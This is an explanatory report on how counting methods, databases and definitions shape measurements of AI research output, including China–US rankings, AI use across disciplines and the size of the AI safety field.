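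The newer collection may therefore have lost many Chinese journals that print English abstracts. The match could be partly luck, since the two counts cover different years. However, CSET reported more than 270 million documents in May 2022, while Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives "over 260 million", which would be odd if the collection had only gained papers. The language limit also affects Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's counts and notes that they cover only articles with an English title or abstract.

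China and the United States can even swap places depending on the type of publication counted. Beckert and Kroll report that Liu and colleagues, who counted only journal articles, found China overtaking the United States in 2011 and publishing more than twice as many by 2020. But in preprint repositories such as arXiv, the United States led in 2021 with 23.5% of AI papers to China's 11.9%, according to the 2023 AI Index. CSET found in an earlier brief that the United States also led at 13 top AI conferences in 2019, with 51% of the papers to China's 31%.

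Beckert and Kroll conclude from the repository figures that China leads in classic areas of AI and lags in newer ones. Publishing habits could explain some of that lag. Papers on arXiv are mostly in English, and a Chinese team that sends its work straight to a journal will not appear there, however new the work is.

Beckert and Kroll also describe a count based on dblp, a computer science bibliography. The count covers journals and conferences that researchers in Würzburg had selected as AI venues. The United States had 38.7% of the papers from 2013 to 2022, and Germany came third. Beckert and Kroll suspect that dblp, which is based in Germany, may include too many German papers. In their OpenAlex comparison, Germany dropped to fifth, but the United States still led China. China leads in many OpenAlex counts for single recent years, so a ten-year total can hide a change of leader.

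### The OECD's live data

The OECD's website OECD.AI has charts of AI research that users can view with data from either OpenAlex or Scopus. Beckert and Kroll report that OpenAlex put China first in 2023, followed by the EU, the United States and India, and that Scopus gave a similar order.

The agreement suggests that the order does not depend on one database, but the OpenAlex ranking has a serious gap because authors' affiliations are available for only about 51% of the AI papers, according to the OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note*. The definition also changed little when the OECD moved from Microsoft Academic Graph to its successor, OpenAlex, since both versions use the database's field labels. Murdick and colleagues found that only 32% of the articles in the earlier version matched those that CSET's classifier selected.

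The OECD offers a fractional count, which divides each paper among its authors' countries. If a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four-sixths of a paper, and China and France get one-sixth each. The AI Index would give each country one full paper. Murdick and colleagues would have given none of them credit, because they left out papers shared between China, the United States and the EU.

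These rules matter more for highly cited papers, which often have authors in both China and the United States. *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* reports that these joint papers made up 28% of highly cited US papers in 2021 and about 17% of China's. These percentages imply that China had about 1.65 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Leaving out the joint papers would raise that ratio to 1.9.

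The OECD also sorts papers into low, medium and high quality by their citations:

Quality score = citations ÷ (upcoming year − year of publication)

A score above 0.946 counts as high quality and a score of 0.828 or less as low. In 2026, a paper from 2025 needs two citations to count as high quality (2 ÷ 2 = 1), and with one citation it scores 0.5 and counts as low. The medium band is so narrow that no paper can fall into it until its citations are divided by at least six. "High quality" therefore means roughly one citation a year, a much lower threshold than the top 10% or 1% used in other studies.

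Governments and their advisers use these figures. An OECD report on AI in Germany called the country "a leader in robotics, automation" and AI research in energy and manufacturing. Beckert and Kroll point out that Germany was only fourth or fifth by number of papers in the areas they checked, far behind China. Automation was a small category, with about 5,000 papers worldwide in 2022, compared with roughly 100,000 for computer vision. Germany was fourth in automation that year, but the OECD report placed it third by adding up papers from several years.

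### Papers, citations or the most cited papers?

Citation counts usually narrow China's lead. In the AI Index, China had 2.4 times as many papers as the United States in 2024 but only 1.6 times as many citations. Analysts who want to measure influence often count only the most cited papers, but they disagree about when, or whether, China overtook the United States by that measure. Examples include the studies by CSET and its staff, an analysis of the top 10% of papers described in KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*, and a 2019 projection by the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute.

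| Papers counted | Analysis | When China overtook the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Murdick and colleagues | 2018 |
| Top 1% | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 (projected) |
| Top 5% | CSET | Level in 2019 |
| Top 10% | CSET | 2016 |
| Top 10% | KrASIA | 2019 |
| Top 10% | ETO | United States ahead for 2017–2022 as a whole |

Murdick and colleagues investigated why their date was seven years earlier than the Allen Institute's, although both used the top 1% of articles by citations. The institute used Microsoft Academic Graph's label for AI, and only 29% of the articles met both definitions. The two teams also assigned 10% of the articles to different countries and treated ties differently. Many articles have the same number of citations, so the top 1% cut-off can fall within a large tied group. Murdick and colleagues included the whole group.

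They also found that changing only the database, among Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, moved the crossover by one to three years. Web of Science recorded fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph for 75% of the articles that appear in both, so the same paper could be in the top 1% in one database and not in the other.

The two top-10% results from CSET and ETO are harder to reconcile, because they come from the same organisation and cover many of the same years. ETO gives the United States 36% of the top papers and China 31%, while the CSET analysis has China ahead from 2016. A change in the collection could explain the difference too. A database that drops Chinese journals loses those journals' papers and the papers' citations of other Chinese work, so some of the remaining Chinese papers fall out of the top 10%.

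Even the figures for one year can change between editions of the same report. The 2022 AI Index gave the United States 29.5% of citations to AI conference papers from 2021, and China 15.3%. The next year's edition put the 2021 shares at 23.9% and 22.0%. Beckert and Kroll note that the report did not explain the change. Papers from 2021 had few citations at the first count, so later citations may have moved the shares, but the data may also have changed.

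The leader also depends on the branch of AI. In the analysis by Murdick and colleagues, China overtook the United States in top-1% papers on computer vision in 2017 and on robotics in 2019, but had not in language processing. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found the United States ahead in highly cited papers on both machine learning and language processing, while the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. The institute used Web of Science, keywords and fractional credit, while CSET used its own collection, field-of-study labels and full credit.

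### Which conclusions about China and the United States hold?

In recent years, China has published more AI papers annually than the United States in every count from a broad database, whether the count used keywords, classifiers or the database's own labels. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, for example, used OpenAlex's own AI category and found China on about twice as many papers as the United States in 2025. The size of the lead is much less certain, ranging from 1.4 times as many papers in ETO's count to 3.7 times in Digital Science's. The lead disappears in collections limited to top conferences or preprints, at least in the years with available figures.

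China's rise is a more reliable finding than any single ranking, because it also appears in the collections where the United States leads. At the 13 top conferences, China's share rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the US share fell from 55% to 51%. Hung (2025), using the OECD's definition and fractional credit, found that the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% in 2000 to less than 25% in 2025, though missing affiliations may exaggerate that fall.

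The United States has narrowly kept its lead among the most cited papers. In the AI Index's list of the 100 most cited AI publications of each year, US institutions contributed to 64 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41. Murdick and colleagues noticed that less strict citation thresholds generally favour China. Consistent with this, Poleg found in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* that China led the top 10% by 2022, when the United States still led the top 100.

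Analysts disagree on when China overtook the United States in influential research, and on who leads in machine learning. A government that based its policy on one of their dates could be relying on how an analyst broke ties between papers. It could also miss differences between branches of AI. In 2020, an official who knew only that China led in top AI papers would not have known that the United States was still ahead in language processing, the branch that produced ChatGPT two years later.

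## How does the method change which disciplines and communities appear to belong?

A paper's country comes from its authors' addresses, but assigning it to a discipline takes judgement. Anyone measuring AI research in public administration, the study of how government agencies work, has to decide which papers are about AI and which are about public administration. In *When AI Classifies*, Shaoming Cheng and Laurie Schintler made both decisions in more than one way and got five sets of papers, most of which overlapped very little.

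### One set of terms, five corpora

In April 2026, Cheng and Schintler put together two collections of English-language public administration research from 1980 onwards. One held the 152,697 records in Web of Science's public administration category. The other held the 246,246 records in OpenAlex's subfield of the same name, to which OpenAlex assigns papers by their main topic.

They then searched five kinds of metadata for the same AI terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "generative AI". In Web of Science, they searched the authors' own words (titles, abstracts and author keywords) and, separately, Keywords Plus. In OpenAlex, they searched titles and abstracts and, separately, two sets of labels that OpenAlex's software assigns, called concepts and keywords. Each label has a score for how closely it fits the paper, and they accepted scores of 0.20 or more.

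| Where the AI terms had to appear | Papers | Papers with a DOI | Median year | Typical outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, authors' words | 959 | 923 | 2024 | Public administration journals, digital government conferences |
| OpenAlex, concepts | 494 | 282 | 2011 | Repositories, technical journals |
| OpenAlex, keywords | 387 | 235 | 2012 | Repositories, technical journals |
| OpenAlex, titles and abstracts | 204 | 189 | 2023 | Social work journals |
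| Web of Science, Keywords Plus | 133 | 125 | 2024 | Not reported |

Cheng and Schintler matched papers between the corpora by DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a publication. The largest corpus shared only two DOIs with the OpenAlex concepts corpus. The two OpenAlex label corpora overlapped much more, since all 235 papers in the keywords corpus that had a DOI were also in the concepts corpus.

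In the largest corpus, the field appears to be new and to have taken off in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, in journals such as *Public Administration Review* and *Regulation & Governance*. Social workers seem to have a large place in the field when it is viewed through the titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, where *Social Work Education* and *The British Journal of Social Work* are among the main outlets. In the concepts corpus, the field is more than 40 years old and has grown at an almost constant pace. Its outlets include Zenodo, a general repository, and *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, an engineering journal. No outlet was in the top 20 of all three corpora.

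The same corpus can look more or less technical depending on which words an analyst counts. In the largest corpus, the most common terms after "artificial intelligence" were "machine learning" and "natural language processing" in the author keywords, but "public sector" and "political" in the titles and abstracts.

### Is the cause the labels or the databases?

Cheng and Schintler conclude that systems for classifying research are not neutral and can shape how people see a field. They acknowledge that the two databases also differ in coverage, in how they define disciplines and in how many records have DOIs. Their counts of shared papers allow a rough test of each explanation separately.

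Missing DOIs could hide a fair amount of overlap. Only 57% of the papers in the concepts corpus had a DOI, so the other 212 could not be matched. In the largest corpus, 36 papers had none. If all of these papers had a match in the other corpus, the corpora would share 250 papers instead of two. That would still be only 26% of the largest corpus, and the true overlap is probably far smaller.

The databases' different collections of public administration research explain much more. One search covered titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science, and the other covered titles and abstracts in OpenAlex. Both used the same AI terms, and neither relied on OpenAlex's AI labels. Yet they shared only eight DOIs, and missing DOIs could raise the overlap to 59 at most. The additional keyword field may explain some of the difference, as may missing abstracts in OpenAlex. But many of the Web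 of Science papers should have AI terms in their titles, so OpenAlex had probably filed most of them under other subfields, such as political science or information systems.

The social work journals point to the same cause, since OpenAlex's subfield evidently includes a lot of social work, for which Web of Science has a separate category. The AI terms also appeared in about 0.63% of the papers in the Web of Science collection but only 0.08% of those in the much larger OpenAlex collection.

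Comparing the two search methods within OpenAlex isolates the effect of the labels, because the database and the collection stay the same. Searching titles and abstracts found 189 papers with a DOI, and searching OpenAlex's concepts found 282, with 34 in common. The concepts therefore missed 155 papers whose title or abstract contained an AI term, and added 248 in which the text search had found none. Some of the 248 may be AI research that uses other terms, such as a 1985 paper on an expert system for tax officials, and others may have the wrong label. Cheng and Schintler did not check the papers for relevance, so their results do not show how many are errors.

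The labels also account for most of the difference in the time trend. Both searches of authors' text gave a median year of 2023 or 2024, regardless of database, while OpenAlex's labels gave 2011 or 2012, making the field appear more than a decade older. The choice of database changed which journals appeared to make up the field.

The search terms probably make the text-based corpora look even newer. Cheng and Schintler left out "random forest", "support vector machine" and "neural network" because they thought such specific techniques would fragment the search and add little. A city analyst's paper on using a random forest to predict which restaurants will fail a health inspection is therefore missing unless it also contains a broader term. This is common, since more than half of the random forest articles that Liu and colleagues found matched none of their core terms. "Expert system" is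 not on the list either, although it was a standard term for AI in the 1980s.

A cleaner test would compare how the two databases classify the papers they both contain. Without that step, the figure of two shared papers reflects how the databases define public administration more than how they identify AI research.

### How far has AI spread through the sciences?

The same problems affect estimates of how much each science uses AI. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, Gao and Wang (2023) measured AI phrases in 19 disciplines. Duede and colleagues searched abstracts in 20 fields, and the science chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* covers the natural sciences. Castro-Torres and colleagues used a language model to look for AI methods in abstracts from every field.

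| Study | Database | What counts as AI | Accuracy check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Wang | Microsoft Academic Graph, to 2019 | One phrase from a hand-checked list | Precision 83%, recall 87% | Computer science's score rose from 0.5% (2000) to 1.3% (2019) |
| Duede and colleagues | Semantic Scholar, to 2022 | One term from an expert-reviewed list | None reported | Nearly 9% of papers in 2022 |
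| Stanford HAI | Web of Science, to 2025 | One of seven terms | None reported | 6.8% of natural science articles in 2025 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | OpenAlex, to 2024 | An AI method in the abstract, according to a language model | Precision 86%, recall 98% | 2.8% to 10.7% of papers that report a method, depending on the domain |

These results cannot be read as a trend over time. Duede and colleagues' 9% for 2022 is higher than Stanford HAI's 6.8% for 2025 because the methods differed, not because AI became less common. Duede and colleagues included computer science and engineering, which Stanford HAI left out of its count of the natural sciences, and they probably used a longer list of terms.

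The percentages also have different denominators. Castro-Torres and colleagues divided the number of papers using AI by the number whose abstracts reported any research method, which was about half of all papers in 2024. Their 10.7% for the physical sciences and engineering would be roughly 5% of all the papers they studied in that domain.

#### Gao and Wang's phrases

Gao and Wang began with papers that Microsoft Academic Graph had labelled as artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing or pattern recognition. They extracted phrases of two or three words from the titles and abstracts, kept those that matched known topics under these five labels, and narrowed the list by hand. A paper in any discipline counted as using AI if it contained at least one of the remaining phrases.

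To check precision, they read a random sample of 100 such papers. Fourteen had one of the five AI labels, 69 applied AI to another subject, and 17 appeared to be false positives that contained only less typical AI phrases. This gives an estimated precision of 83%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%.

A search for the five labels alone would have found only 14 of the 83 relevant papers in the sample. Going by this sample, including applications makes the field about six times as large, and nearly all of the added papers also concern another subject, such as medicine or geology.

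Gao and Wang tested their search phrases on 100 arXiv papers with AI or machine-learning tags, and the phrases missed 12. That implies a recall of 88%, though they report 87%. Researchers had put these papers in AI categories themselves, so the test does not show how many papers by ecologists or lawyers the phrases would miss.

Precision is also likely to be lower in disciplines that use little AI. If the phrases wrongly match 0.5% of papers in every discipline, a discipline where 10% of papers use AI will appear to have about 10.5%. A discipline where only 0.5% use it will appear to have about 1%, twice the true figure.

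Their main measure, the direct AI impact score, is not a share of papers. For each discipline and year, it is:

Score = the sum, over all AI phrases, of (mentions per paper in the discipline × mentions per paper in AI research)

If a phrase appears 0.02 times per biology paper and 0.2 times per AI paper, it adds 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percentage points, to biology's score. A discipline that uses currently popular techniques will score higher than one that uses rarer techniques just as often. When Gao and Wang gave every phrase equal weight, the new scores were highly correlated with the original ones.

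#### Two lists without an accuracy check

Duede and colleagues expanded their list in three rounds, each followed by an expert review. The experts removed "hyperparameter" and "convolutional", for example, because both words have non-AI meanings in statistics and mathematics. Removing such terms should improve precision, but the paper does not include the final list or estimate its precision or recall, so readers cannot tell from it whether the true figure for 2022 is closer to 7% or 12%.

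Stanford HAI publishes its seven search terms, so anyone with access to Web of Science can repeat the search. Four are long-established ("artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "neural network" and "deep learning"), and three became common only recently ("generative AI", "large language model" and "foundation model"). Stanford HAI ran a topic search, so some papers may have matched only through Keywords Plus. It describes the results as "AI-mentioning papers", which is more accurate than "papers that use AI".

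#### A language model and its human checkers

Castro-Torres and colleagues did the most thorough check. Five people with backgrounds in engineering, the social sciences and the life sciences read 911 abstracts, with three of them reading each abstract. They decided whether each abstract reported a research method and whether that method was a form of AI.

The readers agreed with each other on the second question only 75.4% of the time. Hard cases included elastic net regularisation, a statistical technique for keeping a regression model simple, and the artificial bee colony algorithm, a search method based on how bees look for food. The model's precision was 83.0% against the labels the readers had agreed on among themselves. It rose to 85.8% after the readers settled their disagreements with the model in a further round. The second figure is probably too high, because people who see the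 model's answer may be persuaded by it even when it is wrong.

### Which sciences appear to use AI most?

Two of these studies rank the life sciences and physical sciences in opposite order. Stanford HAI found AI terms in 8.8% of Earth science articles in 2025, 6.5% of life science articles and 5.8% of physical science articles. For 2024, Castro-Torres and colleagues put the physical sciences and engineering first, at 10.7%, followed by the life sciences (4.4%), the health sciences (3.8%) and the social sciences and humanities (2.8%).

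Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies classify computer science. Castro-Torres and colleagues used OpenAlex's domains, which count computer science as a physical science, and 23.5% of computer science papers that reported a method used AI. Stanford HAI's physical sciences category covers subjects such as physics, chemistry and mathematics. Chemistry and materials science were the two lowest fields in Castro-Torres and colleagues' physical domain, so a group that includes chemistry but not computer science would be expected to rank much lower.

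Domain averages also hide large differences between fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI in about 10% of neuroscience papers that reported a method but in fewer than 1% of those in ecology, although both are life sciences. The share was 5.7% in business and management, higher than the average for medicine, and less than 1% in education and the humanities.

The social sciences are the hardest to classify. Stanford HAI's count leaves them out, and Duede and colleagues excluded sociology and law. Castro-Torres and colleagues included the social sciences, and their 60 search terms found more papers in these fields than the language model did, supposedly because some papers discuss AI without using it.

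The list of terms gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers kept the 60 candidate terms that four colleagues, from sociology, archaeology, law and media studies, all rated as AI-related. The published list includes "training model" and "fine tuning" but not "artificial intelligence". A paper about a training model for new teachers would therefore match, but a legal scholar's paper on "artificial intelligence in the courts" would match only if it used another term on the list. Some of the extra papers may have nothing to do with AI, and many papers that discuss it may be missing.

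### Do papers about AI form a community of their own?

Duede and colleagues wanted to know whether AI research was blending into each field or staying separate. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers. For each field and year, they averaged the lists separately for AI papers and for all other papers. They compared both averages with the average for AI papers in computer science.

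Between 1985 and 2023, AI papers in many fields came to resemble computer science much more closely. The similarity rose by 58% in agricultural and food sciences, 43% in chemistry and 37% in medicine, but fell by 19% in philosophy, 14% in art and 12% in education. A likely explanation is the difference between papers that use AI and papers that discuss it, which Duede and colleagues could not separate. Chemists increasingly use the same deep-learning methods as computer scientists, whereas philosophers can write about AI in the terms of their own discipline.

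The AI papers also became less similar to the rest of their field's research in 16 of the 20 fields, all except philosophy, linguistics, psychology and art. Duede and colleagues compare AI and the rest of science to oil and water because AI papers are spreading to more journals without mixing well with the other work there.

The keyword list may exaggerate this separation. A paper enters the AI group only if its abstract contains a term from a list that came largely from technical papers on arXiv, so the group will resemble computer science. A sociology paper that studies the same software but calls it "the algorithm" falls into the other group. If the list had included social researchers' terms, the two groups might have looked more alike in fields such as political science.

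Citations give some independent support. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of papers using AI methods cited at least one work from computer science, compared with less than 30% of other papers. But they used a language model to select papers that used AI as a method, so this result applies to users of AI, not its critics.

### How large is AI safety research?

AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, shows how the definition of a small field can determine its size. The most widely quoted estimate comes from CSET's observatory, ETO. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 2% of AI research. For papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the figure was 5%.

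CSET trained its classifiers for AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics on arXiv's subject tags, but arXiv has no tag for AI safety. Aiken and colleagues list safety among CSET's topics without explaining how CSET labelled the examples for it, but ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes the criteria. A paper on specific methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count. A paper that makes AI systems more accurate or efficient in general probably would not, even though an inaccurate system can be dangerous. Work that might only indirectly inform a definition of fairness for a future system also does not count.

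The boundary therefore excludes many engineers who make AI more reliable and some philosophers whose ideas could influence how AI behaves. It also excludes safety researchers who publish only on blogs and forums, because scholarly databases rarely include their work.

Newer CSET data, reported by the technology news site OODA Loop, show that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled. The number of safety papers was therefore 4.15 times as large, so safety's share of AI research can at most have roughly doubled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* added data for 2023 and found an especially big jump that year, though safety was still a very small part of the total. A count limited to leading machine-learning conferences could give a higher share for safety, because it would leave out most of the applied papers that make up so much of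 AI research.

Another approach is to count people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) adds up the staff of organisations that work on AI safety, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Google DeepMind, and arrives at the equivalent of 620 full-time technical researchers. An earlier version of its model had predicted 484.

These 620 people cannot have written most of the papers that CSET counted. Five per cent of the 172,621 American AI papers in Semafor's report is about 8,600 over five years, or more than 1,700 a year from one country. Most of the authors must have been academics and company researchers outside the organisations on the list. The safety field has hundreds of researchers or thousands, depending on whether it includes professors who publish a single paper on robustness.

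### Who counts as an AI researcher?

The choice of method also affects studies of who collaborates on AI and who benefits from it. Gao and Wang studied AI papers outside computer science that had at least two authors. They first counted anyone who had published more often in computer science than in any other field as an AI researcher. By that definition, about 40% of the papers had specialists in the paper's own discipline but no computer scientists, and about a third had both.

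This definition is convenient but imprecise. A computer scientist who designs databases and has never worked on AI counts as an AI researcher, while a radiologist with 12 AI papers among her 20 publications does not. Gao and Wang therefore tried a second definition, which counts people as AI researchers if they have published at least three AI papers and those papers make up more than half of their output. This includes the radiologist and excludes the database designer. Their main findings on collaboration held, including that disciplines with higher AI scores collaborate more with AI researchers.

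The second definition changed which people counted but still used Microsoft Academic Graph's labels to decide which papers were about AI. In a separate check, Gao and Wang replaced those labels, first with 20 common AI topics and then with four arXiv categories. They report that their main findings largely held in both cases.

Gao and Wang also compared researchers by gender and race. People who collaborated with AI researchers were more likely to be in the top 5% of their field, both by number of papers and by number of highly cited papers. The link was stronger for men than for women and stronger for white researchers than for others, and it held under both definitions of an AI researcher. But Gao and Wang used software to infer gender and race from names, and kept only the people whose names it classified with high confidence. Such software is less accurate for East Asian names, so the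 comparison may well leave out many researchers from China and Korea.

The comparison of disciplines takes its demographic data from a survey of people with American doctorates rather than from names. Disciplines with a higher share of women tended to have lower AI scores, with a correlation of −0.56 across 15 disciplines. The correlation for the share of scientists from underrepresented minorities was −0.73. With so few disciplines, one or two technical ones that employ few women could strongly influence the result. The comparison is also between disciplines rather than individuals, so it does not show that women use AI less than men in the same discipline.

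Part of the correlation may arise because Gao and Wang searched only titles and abstracts for AI use. The *PLOS ONE* results from Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that abstracts reveal less of the AI use in the social sciences and humanities (21%) than in the physical sciences and engineering (29%). Women are better represented in many of the social sciences, so missing more AI use there makes disciplines with more women appear to use less AI than they do. The eight-point gap is probably too small to explain the whole correlation, since AI use differs much more between computer science and sociology.
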